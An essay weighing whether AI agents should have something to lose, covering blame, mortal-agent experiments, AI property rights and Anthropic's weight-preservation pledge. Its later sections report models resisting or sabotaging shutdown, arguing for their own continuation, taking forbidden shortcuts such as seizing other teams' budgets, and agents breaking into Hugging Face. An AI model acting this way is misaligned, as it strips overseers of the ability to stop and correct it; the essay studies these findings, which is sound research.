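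OpenAI's spokesperson objects that California has singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, that supports a rule covering every laboratory. However, the count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and companies may look less hard for incidents if they learn that disclosing them leads to lawsuits. The FAA helps to avoid the same problem in aviation by treating pilots who report their own mistakes leniently. A law on AI could instead punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

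### Blaming the nearest person

Requiring a person to carry the risk can put it on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators took much of the blame, although a control room indicator had led them to believe that an open valve was shut.

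Vallor and Vierkant describe a milder case, in which an airline desk agent faces stranded passengers after an automated system has rebooked them. She has to take their anger but can do almost nothing for them. Taking it does not improve the system, and she loses the chance to do her job well. On Vallor and Vierkant's own theory, blame is supposed to improve the people it reaches, so this kind of blame is wrong.

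DeBardeleben's approvals could create the same problem. An employee who has to approve 1,000 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, and if one causes a disaster, her name will be on the approval. Threatening her with dismissal would not give her more time or information. It might make her refuse more actions, but her employer would probably not tolerate that for long.

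Elish's objection therefore rules out exposing people to risk when they could not have changed the outcome, but leaves the case for exposing those who could. An airline captain is answerable for her flight partly because she can refuse to take off. A company could likewise name someone before it starts using an agent, give that person the power and time to refuse, and make her answerable for the decision. For the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, that person would have needed the power to delay the test until others had checked the barrier around the agents.

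## The case for giving machines something to lose

If nobody can shame or bankrupt an AI agent, people could be made to carry the risk for it, but some researchers would rather give the agent something of its own to lose. Neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed machines that can break down for good if they do not look after themselves. Legal scholars have proposed letting AI agents hold money and computing power that a court could take away.

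### Machines that have to keep themselves going

In a 2019 article, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines bodies whose internal state they must keep within limits. Living things do this through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as temperature and energy within the range they need to survive. Man and Damasio observed that an ordinary machine has only the goals that people give it. A machine that had to regulate itself would have a goal of its own, and events could go well or badly for it. They thought this might give it grounds to care about what it does.

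Damasio and a larger group have since tried to define what such a machine would need. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, decision-making or ability to act bring it closer to a terminal state. A terminal state is one in which nothing the agent does has any further effect. They call an agent mortal if it faces such states and nobody outside will reset it.

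Most simulated agents are not mortal in this sense. When a simulated robot falls off a cliff during training, the software usually puts it back at the start. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which damage builds up, so that sensors become less precise, motors weaken and the agent has less computing power as its energy runs down. The definition is from the agent's own point of view, so an agent could be mortal even if engineers might repair its parts. Whether an AI agent is mortal when its operators can restart it from a checkpoint therefore depends on what counts as the agent.

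### From looking after itself to looking after others

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent could come to care for others without anyone programming it to. They reason that such an agent drifts towards breakdown unless it acts, so it needs a drive to maintain itself. Over a long period, it can best do this by keeping its options open. They call this "empowerment", meaning how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. An opposable thumb increases empowerment because it lets a hand use many more tools. An agent in a terminal state has no empowerment.

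To keep its options open, the agent has to learn what causes what, including how other agents behave, because they can increase or reduce its options. If it expects its future to depend on their health, it has a reason to protect them. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent which cannot fully control even its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings. It may therefore start to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

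The argument from self-maintenance to protecting others depends on agents needing each other, so it works best for cases like two robots repairing a space station. It works much less well for eldercare, one of the uses Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, because a frail patient can do very little for a robot's future. An airline pilot, likewise, can survive even if his passengers do not. The idea that a reliable partner becomes part of the self has a similar gap, since it leaves out strangers and people who behave unpredictably.

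They also expect a mortal agent to avoid gambles it cannot undo, because it has learned that some damage is permanent. This would be a machine version of the incentive effect. But the agent would learn which losses are permanent for itself, and these might not include a passenger's death.

### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used small simulations to test whether agents that look after themselves learn to look after each other. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour that had none. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to adjust an agent towards behaviour that earns a higher score.

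In the simplest task, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each has either high or low energy. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it stays low until it eats. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends. At each step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which does the same for the Partner.

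Yoshida and Man gave each energy level a "drive", a number that measures how far an agent is from its ideal state. It is about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy. The Possessor scores points by reducing its drive. They compared versions of the Possessor that differed in whether it could observe the Partner's energy and in whether the Partner's drive counted towards its own, according to this formula:

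D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Homeostatic coupling means building an agent so that another's distress disturbs an internal variable the agent must keep in range. "Distress" here is only a number, and the experiment does not require the agent to feel anything.

A Possessor without coupling rarely passed food, even when it could see that the Partner was low on energy. A Possessor with coupling kept both agents going. If it could not see the Partner's energy, it passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. If it could, it passed food mainly when the Partner was low.

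Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Passing the food reduces the Partner's drive by about 2.94. With a coupling of 0.5, half of that reduction counts for the Possessor, a gain of 1.47. The Possessor also runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, an average loss of 0.29. Without coupling, it would have only the loss. If both are hungry, a Possessor with a coupling of 0.5 does better by eating first, because its own hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's.

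The other two tasks required more work. In the second, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other. In the third, both agents could move around a field and feed each other. Agents did not help without coupling in either task.

Yoshida and Man also made the first two tasks more realistic by hiding the Partner's energy. Each agent gave off outward signals, which work somewhat like facial expressions. The Possessor learned how its own signals matched its energy, then used this to estimate the Partner's energy. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the fetch-and-carry task.

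| Version of the Possessor | Learned to read its own signals | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Could see the Partner's signals, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupled to its estimate of the Partner's distress | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Agents in this task lose 0.003 units of energy per step and die after falling one unit below their ideal energy level, so a Partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps. Uncoupled Possessors did little better than leaving the Partner to starve. Coupled Possessors did best when they had learned to read signals from their own experience, though results varied widely between runs.

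This is some evidence for giving a machine needs of its own, since it can use them to understand someone else's. But the method assumed that both agents produced signals in exactly the same way. A robot with a low battery does not grimace, so it would have to learn about human pain in some other way.

### Sharing a fate was not enough

In all three tasks, the run ended for both agents if either one died. The agents therefore already shared a fate in a crude sense, yet the uncoupled ones still did not help. In the simplest task, this is because an agent that keeps eating stays at high energy, where it scores zero at every step, so it loses nothing when the run stops. A shared ending changes an agent's behaviour only if its training makes the ending count as a loss.

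The third task also tests interdependence. At each step, each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, but without coupling they did not learn to. This seems to be evidence against the argument that interdependence leads to care.

However, the agents were very short-sighted. Yoshida and Man's settings made a reward 100 steps away worth about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away worth less than 1%. An agent would wait 2,000 steps on average for an accident, so the chance of needing a rescue hardly counted. Christov-Moore and colleagues make their claim about agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent might have learned to look after its partner, but nobody has shown this yet. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the result that helping arose only with coupling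 as support for the idea that a self can expand to include others. The result fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the agents helped because designers had put half of the partner's distress into their scores.

### How strong the coupling has to be

Yoshida and Man used a single coupling strength. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, varied the strength in a simpler agent that does not learn. The agent follows rules its designer wrote and plans by predicting its own internal state after each possible action, so it is possible to calculate exactly when it will share.

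In Sanyal's one-step task, an agent with an energy of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, holds one item of food. Its partner has 0.20. If the agent eats, it ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44. The agent switches from eating to passing at a coupling strength of about 0.91, so it has to count the partner's distress almost as heavily as its own. The coupling needed is much higher than in Yoshida and Man's simplest task, where a well-fed agent risked very little by sharing. In Sanyal's task, an agent that shares gives up as much energy as its partner gains.

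The figure of 0.91 applies only to those starting energies in that task. In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Sanyal tried coupling strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and when the agents used energy slowly, every strength from 0.25 up produced helping. In the detailed comparison, the agent delivered the food at the ninth step, which raised its partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's own from 0.745 to 0.605.

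When Sanyal raised the rate at which agents used energy and changed how much the food was worth, no coupling strength produced a rescue. Even agents that fully counted their partner's distress did not deliver the food. The results do not distinguish rescues that were impossible in the time available from those that required too great a sacrifice. In either case, an agent strongly coupled to someone can still fail to help when conditions are hard, which is when people would need it most.

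Sanyal also fed the agent a false reading of its partner's energy, and the agent stopped helping. This shows that it was responding to its partner's actual condition, not just to an extra number.

The finding that observation alone changes nothing is less informative than it sounds because, as Sanyal acknowledges, setting the coupling to zero removes the only way the partner could affect the agent's score. An agent built differently might help after simply observing a need. Sanyal also stresses that he added no separate reward for the partner's welfare, but the quantities the planner is designed to keep low include both agents' combined distress, which in practice is close to rewarding the agent for helping.

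### Why a pilot's fear protects the passengers

In these experiments, the Possessor could eat the food or give it away, so looking after itself did not help its partner. A pilot's fear for himself protects his passengers because the aircraft ties his survival to theirs. Fear can fail to protect passengers when the person in charge can save himself without them, as the captain of the Costa Concordia did by leaving the ship.

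Giving a machine something to lose could therefore make it more dangerous if its losses do not match people's. Suppose engineers built a care robot to avoid damaging its motors, and it was lifting a patient who was too heavy for it. To protect its motors, it would have to let go. The engineers could fix this by making the patient's fall count as a large loss for the robot. But then the link to the patient would keep the patient safe, and the robot's drive to protect its motors would compete with that link, just as the Possessor's hunger competed with the Partner's.

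A machine's own needs could still be useful in other ways. A robot with a flat battery cannot help anyone, and Yoshida and Man's agents used their own states to interpret their partners' states. But neither set of experiments included an agent that had no needs and responded only to its partner's distress, so they cannot show that a machine must be vulnerable to protect others.

### Letting an AI own things

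Most AI agents have no body to damage, but courts can fine companies, which have no bodies either. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes a proposal to let robots and AI systems hold assets so that courts could fine them too.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop this into an argument about avoiding conflict. They consider future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. Under present law, a company owns its AI systems and can switch them off or reprogram them. It will want to do so when a system's goals differ from the company's, since a system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than one that shares 80%. The system has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off.

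Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment hardly helps, because it already expects its owner to switch it off and so has nothing more to lose by misbehaving.

Their solution is to give such systems the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. People could then offer an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a single promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue. Ordinary trade avoids this problem, since each deal is small and both sides want to keep trading.

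Some invented numbers show how trade changes the dilemma. They give the value of each choice to one side, and the other side faces the same choice.

| One side's choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 8 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not prevent every conflict, but they see rights as a precondition for giving AI systems legal duties. *Beyond Control*, an online essay that makes the same case, explains that rights must come first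 because fines can deter an AI only if it has something to protect.

This argument rests on interdependence too, because trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better than people at everything might gain by buying some of their work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from having one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Such gains might keep trade going for a long time, but they do little for people who cannot work.

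*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have a legal right to own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. This would give the AI much more to lose in a conflict, but it would also make the AI harder to punish, because courts could not take that computing power and could collect fines only from whatever else it owned.

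### Companies run by AI agents

Before a court can fine an AI agent, it has to know which one to fine. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

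They propose the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to register publicly. It would act through a secure digital key, and any agent holding the key could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat every action taken with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own, so it could not blame a rogue assistant, and a court would not need to decide how many agents were involved.

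If an A-corp harmed someone, a court could take its money, and without money it could not buy the computing power its agents need to run. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to take precautions and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to go out of business. These are the incentive effect and the filter effect again, and the filter would still be slow where harm is rare.

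An A-corp with little money would have little reason to be careful, because bankruptcy would limit its losses as it would any company's. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the damage they might do. They recognise that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car does not choose which A-corp runs it, which is one reason they think the law should eventually require agents acting in public to register through A-corps. Registration would identify the A-corp but would not ensure that it could pay, so the law would also need to require enough capital or insurance.

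An A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had put in. Arbel and colleagues prefer this because it encourages people to use A-corps, and because they see little point in punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm. Courts could make an owner pay more if, for example, the owner had deliberately left the A-corp without enough money. An owner could withdraw the assets and close the A-corp, so the agent's stake in them would last only as long as the owner allowed.

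### Would an AI agent respond to a fine?

Fines and prison work on people because people want things, fear losing them and feel pain. If an AI agent does none of this, taking its money might seem pointless. DeBardeleben's distinction between predicting a consequence and bearing it also supports this view.

Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence does not require feelings. An agent that pursues a goal changes its plan when circumstances change. If a software tool is missing, it finds another, and if a computer is too slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A fine that leaves it unable to buy computing power is another obstacle to its goal, so a capable agent should avoid actions likely to lead to a fine. In their online simulation, readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. This might persuade a sceptic that models take into account penalties described to them, but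 it is much weaker evidence about an agent with real assets and a chance to hide what it has done.

A simpler way to influence an agent is to train it to avoid harm. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that, to an economist, property rights are just a way of deciding what someone gets rewarded for. On this view, giving an AI property is equivalent to choosing its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training. If developers could choose that rule perfectly, they would not need to give the AI property.

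Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to have something to lose because developers cannot reliably control the agents' goals. An agent may finish training with goals nobody intended, but almost any goal requires computing power. The threat of losing that power could influence an agent even when its developers do not know its goals. This is an advantage over coupling, which works only if designers choose the right quantity to couple the agent to.

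But the threat affects only goals that the agent has not yet achieved. An agent whose only purpose is to book one flight has no use for money after the booking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test, and a fine imposed months later would not have affected whether they completed it. Developers could make fines matter more by giving agents goals that last for years, but those agents would also have more reason to resist being switched off.

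## The case that an agent with no fear for itself is safer

A care robot that put a high value on its own motors might drop a patient to protect them. Some researchers conclude from conflicts like this that engineers should not try to make machines fear for themselves. They think self-concern competes with concern for others, and that a machine without self-concern could do well at some things that frightened people do badly.

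### Holding fire when the target is uncertain

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has applied this argument to war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a dark doorway may shoot because he could be killed if he waits, while a robot can wait or move closer until it identifies the person. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that robots could take risks to protect civilians, which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find hard.

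A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an armed enemy in the doorway would have a 50% chance of killing anyone who waited, and a shot would certainly kill whoever is standing there. If we ignore any military benefit from killing an enemy, a soldier who valued a civilian's life as highly as his own would shoot only if he were more than 67% sure that the figure was an enemy. If he valued his own life five times as highly, he would shoot if he were more than 29% sure. A robot that valued itself at a hundredth of a civilian's life would wait until it was 99.5% sure.

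The robot is patient because it values the civilian much more than itself. If its designers gave the civilian's life the same low value, it would shoot at 67%, just like the first soldier. Taking away fear removes one reason to shoot, but the designers still have to make the robot value the civilian's life.

People who fly armed drones are in no danger, so they could wait before firing, yet Arkin cites reports that blame drone crews for civilian deaths. He also worries that killing from a great distance lets people pretend their targets are not human.

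His evidence about soldiers mostly concerns anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them, or by damaging their property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. A machine without anger might avoid such abuse, but the argument about holding fire depends on how often soldiers shoot civilians out of fear for themselves, which the survey does not show.

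### Recognition and orders

A robot can hold fire in doubtful cases only if it can tell which cases are doubtful. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), thinks Arkin badly underestimates this problem. A robot would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving, in poor light and from any angle. Even if it recognises a rifle, the person carrying it may not be fighting, because in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier is not a legitimate target, but he may look just like a soldier lying in ambush.

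Sparrow also points out that the laws of war forbid attacks that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage gained. Judging this requires predicting how the enemy will respond and what other chances to attack may arise. He doubted that any computer could do it without human-level general intelligence. Software has become much better at recognising objects since he wrote, so the umbrella is probably a smaller problem now than the wounded soldier.

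A robot that is unsure whether to shoot can hold fire if waiting endangers only the robot. Arkin's *Counterpoint*, a short article in a computing magazine, limits armed robots to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or stopping snipers. But if soldiers are following the robot into a room, or a sniper is shooting at a crowd, other people may die while it waits. In those cases, the robot's indifference to its own destruction does not settle how long it should hold fire.

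A machine with no fear for itself will also carry out a bad order without hesitating. Arkin says a commander could sacrifice such a robot without reservation. The commander could just as easily send it to attack a village. Arkin mentions a 1947 study in which only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed those figures, but if soldiers are often reluctant to kill, that reluctance has probably protected some civilians too. Arkin recognises that armies might not want robots that can refuse orders.

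The people who give the orders may also become less careful. A government that can send machines instead of soldiers loses less by going to war and may do so more readily, which is a form of moral hazard. Arkin lists this among the objections to his view and answers it in other writings. He supports a moratorium on such weapons until they meet international standards, which he does not expect to happen soon.

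### A reason to resist being stopped

Outside war, the main advantage of a machine with no concern for itself may be that people can stop it. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that an AI system far more capable than people could be safe only if it placed no value on its own survival. A system that valued its survival would have a reason to resist people's attempts to switch it off or correct it, which they might need to do because something had gone wrong.

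In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt raises a similar worry about giving agents something to lose. Lawyers and economists usually rely on rewards for good work and penalties for disloyalty to keep human agents loyal to the people they act for. AI agents do not automatically want money or freedom, so developers would first have to make them want these things.

Kolt thinks that making an agent value its own money or freedom could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to earn more of it at its principal's expense. For example, an agent that booked flights might choose the airline that paid it the largest commission. Human travel agents face the same temptation, and the law has developed duties of loyalty to control it. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and switching an agent off is one of the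 main ways to stop a harmful one.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows what he is doing and lacks the motive to stop, but an AI customer service agent that gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar case often lacks the competence to give a right one, and a fine would not make it more competent. His argument is weaker where the agent is competent and pursues the wrong goal, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done.

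DeBardeleben, who wants people around the agent to bear the consequences of its actions, adds that punishment could teach an agent to hide its mistakes. An agent that wanted to keep its authority might conceal a defect that would lead its operators to withdraw that authority. This would be especially harmful with software, because copies share defects. An agent with nothing to lose would not need the leniency that the FAA shows pilots who report their own mistakes.

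DeBardeleben accepts that punishment could deter an agent if the people in charge could impose it reliably and without giving the agent new reasons to evade them, but he considers this a demanding condition. He also observes that most systems in use have no lasting preferences about their own future, so for now the danger would come mainly from efforts to give them such preferences.

### What models did when told they would be shut down

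Researchers have tested whether language models already behave as if they wanted to keep existing. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that a new version would replace it. The model argued for being kept, particularly if the replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes used harmful ones.

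*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes shutdown tests by Palisade Research, an American non-profit. Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions.

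The results depended heavily on the model and the wording. When Palisade made it clearer that allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear in most models. Models resisted more when told they would never be run again. *Existential Indifference* cites a highest resistance rate of 97%, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for inconsistency rather than sabotage. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. They counted how often a model recommended itself in both roles.

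Thirteen of the 23 models favored themselves both as the old system and as the new one in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4. Models often mentioned risks of switching when they were the old system and dismissed the same risks when they were the new one. A model that answered at random would favor itself in both roles 25% of the time, but it would favor the other system in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that the second pattern was extremely rare.

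### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that these models want to survive. The main alternative is that they want to finish the task, or are confused about which instruction matters more. In its test, Palisade told a model to solve the problems but warned it that it would soon be unable to. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who examined the test in 2025, thought this ambiguity might explain the resistance. Their view is supported by the fall in resistance from 79 runs to 7 after one instruction was added. But it is harder to explain in this way why models resisted more when they would never run again, since that does not change the task.

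The models may also have been playing a part. Language models learn from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a test about an imminent shutdown may resemble the start of such a story. The study by Migliarini and colleagues seems particularly open to this reading, because its prompts gave the models an identity and the models then argued for whichever side they had been given. Arguing for an assigned role is a poor trait in an impartial adviser, but it doesn't require a wish to survive.

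The immediate damage from a sabotaged shutdown is the same whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions would help a confused model but might do little for one that valued its survival more than obedience.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to separate some of these causes by giving ten models seven realistic computing jobs, such as saving a long piece of work before a cost limit ended it. Each job had an approved method and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown, while others involved taking another team's budget or account. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table covers seven of the eight conditions, with 210 runs in each.

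| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method available | 4 |
| The same, but success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential stakes added | 3 |
| Rules vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut most often when the approved method was blocked, and describing the stakes as higher made almost no difference. A review of the records linked 83 cases to the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the approved method first. These results are more consistent with an agent trying to complete a job than with one trying to save itself. They cannot rule out a wish to survive, though, because the jobs were short simulations and only some involved a shutdown.

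Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. Either model's true rate could still be almost 2%, because a model with that rate would have about a one in 20 chance of never taking the shortcut in 168 runs.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI models. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the tendency but has serious flaws. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so its findings may not apply to the latest ones.

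### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

If the prospect of replacement does make a model more dangerous, a company could make replacement less final. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires old models, because the cost of keeping them available rises with their number, but it could run a retired model again later.

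Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users become attached to a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic says it also trains models to respond better to the prospect of replacement, and it sees the promise as a way to make the real situation less troubling to them.

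The proposals for mortal machines and finable agents would give an agent something to lose so that it behaves well. For safety, Anthropic is instead reducing what a model loses, so that it has less reason to behave badly. A company could not easily do both, since a threat to delete a model's weights would mean little if the company had promised to keep them.

Tests give the idea some support. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when it was permanent, and the models Migliarini and colleagues studied showed less bias when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of themselves. But nobody appears to have tested whether Anthropic's promise changes behaviour, and it could only do so if a model knew about the promise and believed it.

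Keeping the weights also does not address every reason a model might have to resist. Claude Opus 4 objected most to a replacement that did not share its values. If a model cares what its successor will do, storing its own weights does not help much. A stored model cannot finish its work either.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records its preferences, though it has not promised to act on them. The first model to go through the whole process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying customers can still use the model, and Anthropic gave it a place to publish essays after it asked for a way to share its thoughts. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the original promise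 and said it went further than anything he had seen from other AI labs.

### Any goal gives an agent a reason to continue

Even an agent that places no value on its own survival may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot complete its task once it is off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying on and acquiring resources. *Existential Indifference* predicts that a model with no attachment to its own survival would not resist shutdown, but that holds only if attachment causes the resistance.

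To see how far a lack of self-concern helps, suppose an agent can earn 10 points by completing a task and expects to lose 3 points by resisting a shutdown. The table shows what the agent would lose by being switched off at different stages.

| What the agent values | At the start | Nearly finished | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The task, and 5 points for continuing to run | 15 | 6 | 5 |

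The agent that values only the task would resist at the start, when the 10 points it could gain exceed the 3 it would lose by resisting, but not later. The agent that also values itself would resist at every stage, even when it had nothing left to do. Raising the loss from resisting to 12 points would make the first agent comply throughout, but the second would still resist at the start. An agent with no concern for itself is therefore easier to control, but it may still resist being stopped.

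Developers could reduce the remaining reason by changing what counts as success. An agent that earned the full 10 points for stopping when asked would lose nothing by complying, though it might then try to provoke people into stopping it. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried simpler measures that also didn't require the agent to fear anything. Without these measures, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved method was blocked. Reminding them of the rules, stating the limits more clearly or giving them an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18.

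Developers also cannot assume that a model has no attitude to its own survival just because they did not intend it to have one. Kolt notes that some researchers expect such an attitude to arise without deliberate design. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how training can produce it. The researchers trained models on examples that treated continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The models argued to be kept running by pointing to unfinished work and to relationships with users that would be lost. In one reported conversation, the model argued strongly but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

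## What can be lost by an agent that can be copied and restored

The three views of AI agents disagree about whether an agent should have something to lose, but they all depend on what it could lose. A pilot who dies in a crash loses the rest of his life. In the same crash, an AI agent might lose an hour of work, be removed from every other aircraft in the fleet, or lose nothing, depending on what its operators saved and on what counts as the agent.

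### How much risk an hour is worth

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose someone can gain g by taking a risk that has a probability p of ending in an accident. The accident would cost the decision-maker L and cost other people H. The decision-maker gives other people's losses a weight w, which is 0 if it ignores them and 1 if it counts them as heavily as its own. The average loss is p × (L + wH), and the risk is worth taking if the gain is larger than that. So the decision-maker accepts the risk when

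p < g / (L + wH)

Suppose a pilot could save one hour by flying through a storm instead of around it. If he has 40 years left to live, he has about 350,000 hours to lose. If he cares nothing for his passengers, he takes the risk only when the chance of a crash is below 1 in 350,000. An AI agent whose operators save a checkpoint every hour would lose at most an hour of work in a crash. If it gives other people no weight, it accepts any risk of a crash to save the hour, because its possible loss is no greater than its gain.

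Now suppose 100 people are on board, each with 350,000 hours to live, and the agent gives their hours a weight of 0.01. Together they would lose 35 million hours in a crash, which the agent counts as 350,000. This makes the agent as careful as the selfish pilot, although it would still lose almost nothing itself.

A surgeon falls between the selfish pilot and the indifferent agent. A patient's death does not shorten her life, but it may damage her career. In the table, her assumed average loss is 2,000 hours, about a year's work, and the patient is also assumed to have had 350,000 hours to live.

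| Who decides | Own loss in hours (L) | Weighted harm to others in hours (wH) | Accepts a risk below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pilot | 350,000 | 0 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Pilot with 100 passengers, w = 0.01 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Selfish surgeon | 2,000 | 0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Surgeon, w = 0.1 | 2,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Agent with an hourly checkpoint, w = 0 | 1 at most | 0 | Any risk |
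| The same agent with 100 people at stake, w = 0.01 | 1 at most | 350,000 | 1 in 350,000 |

The surgeon's concern for her career gives patients fairly weak protection on its own. Adding a modest concern for the patient makes her about 18 times as careful, and if she valued the patient's life as highly as her own, she would be as careful as the selfish pilot.

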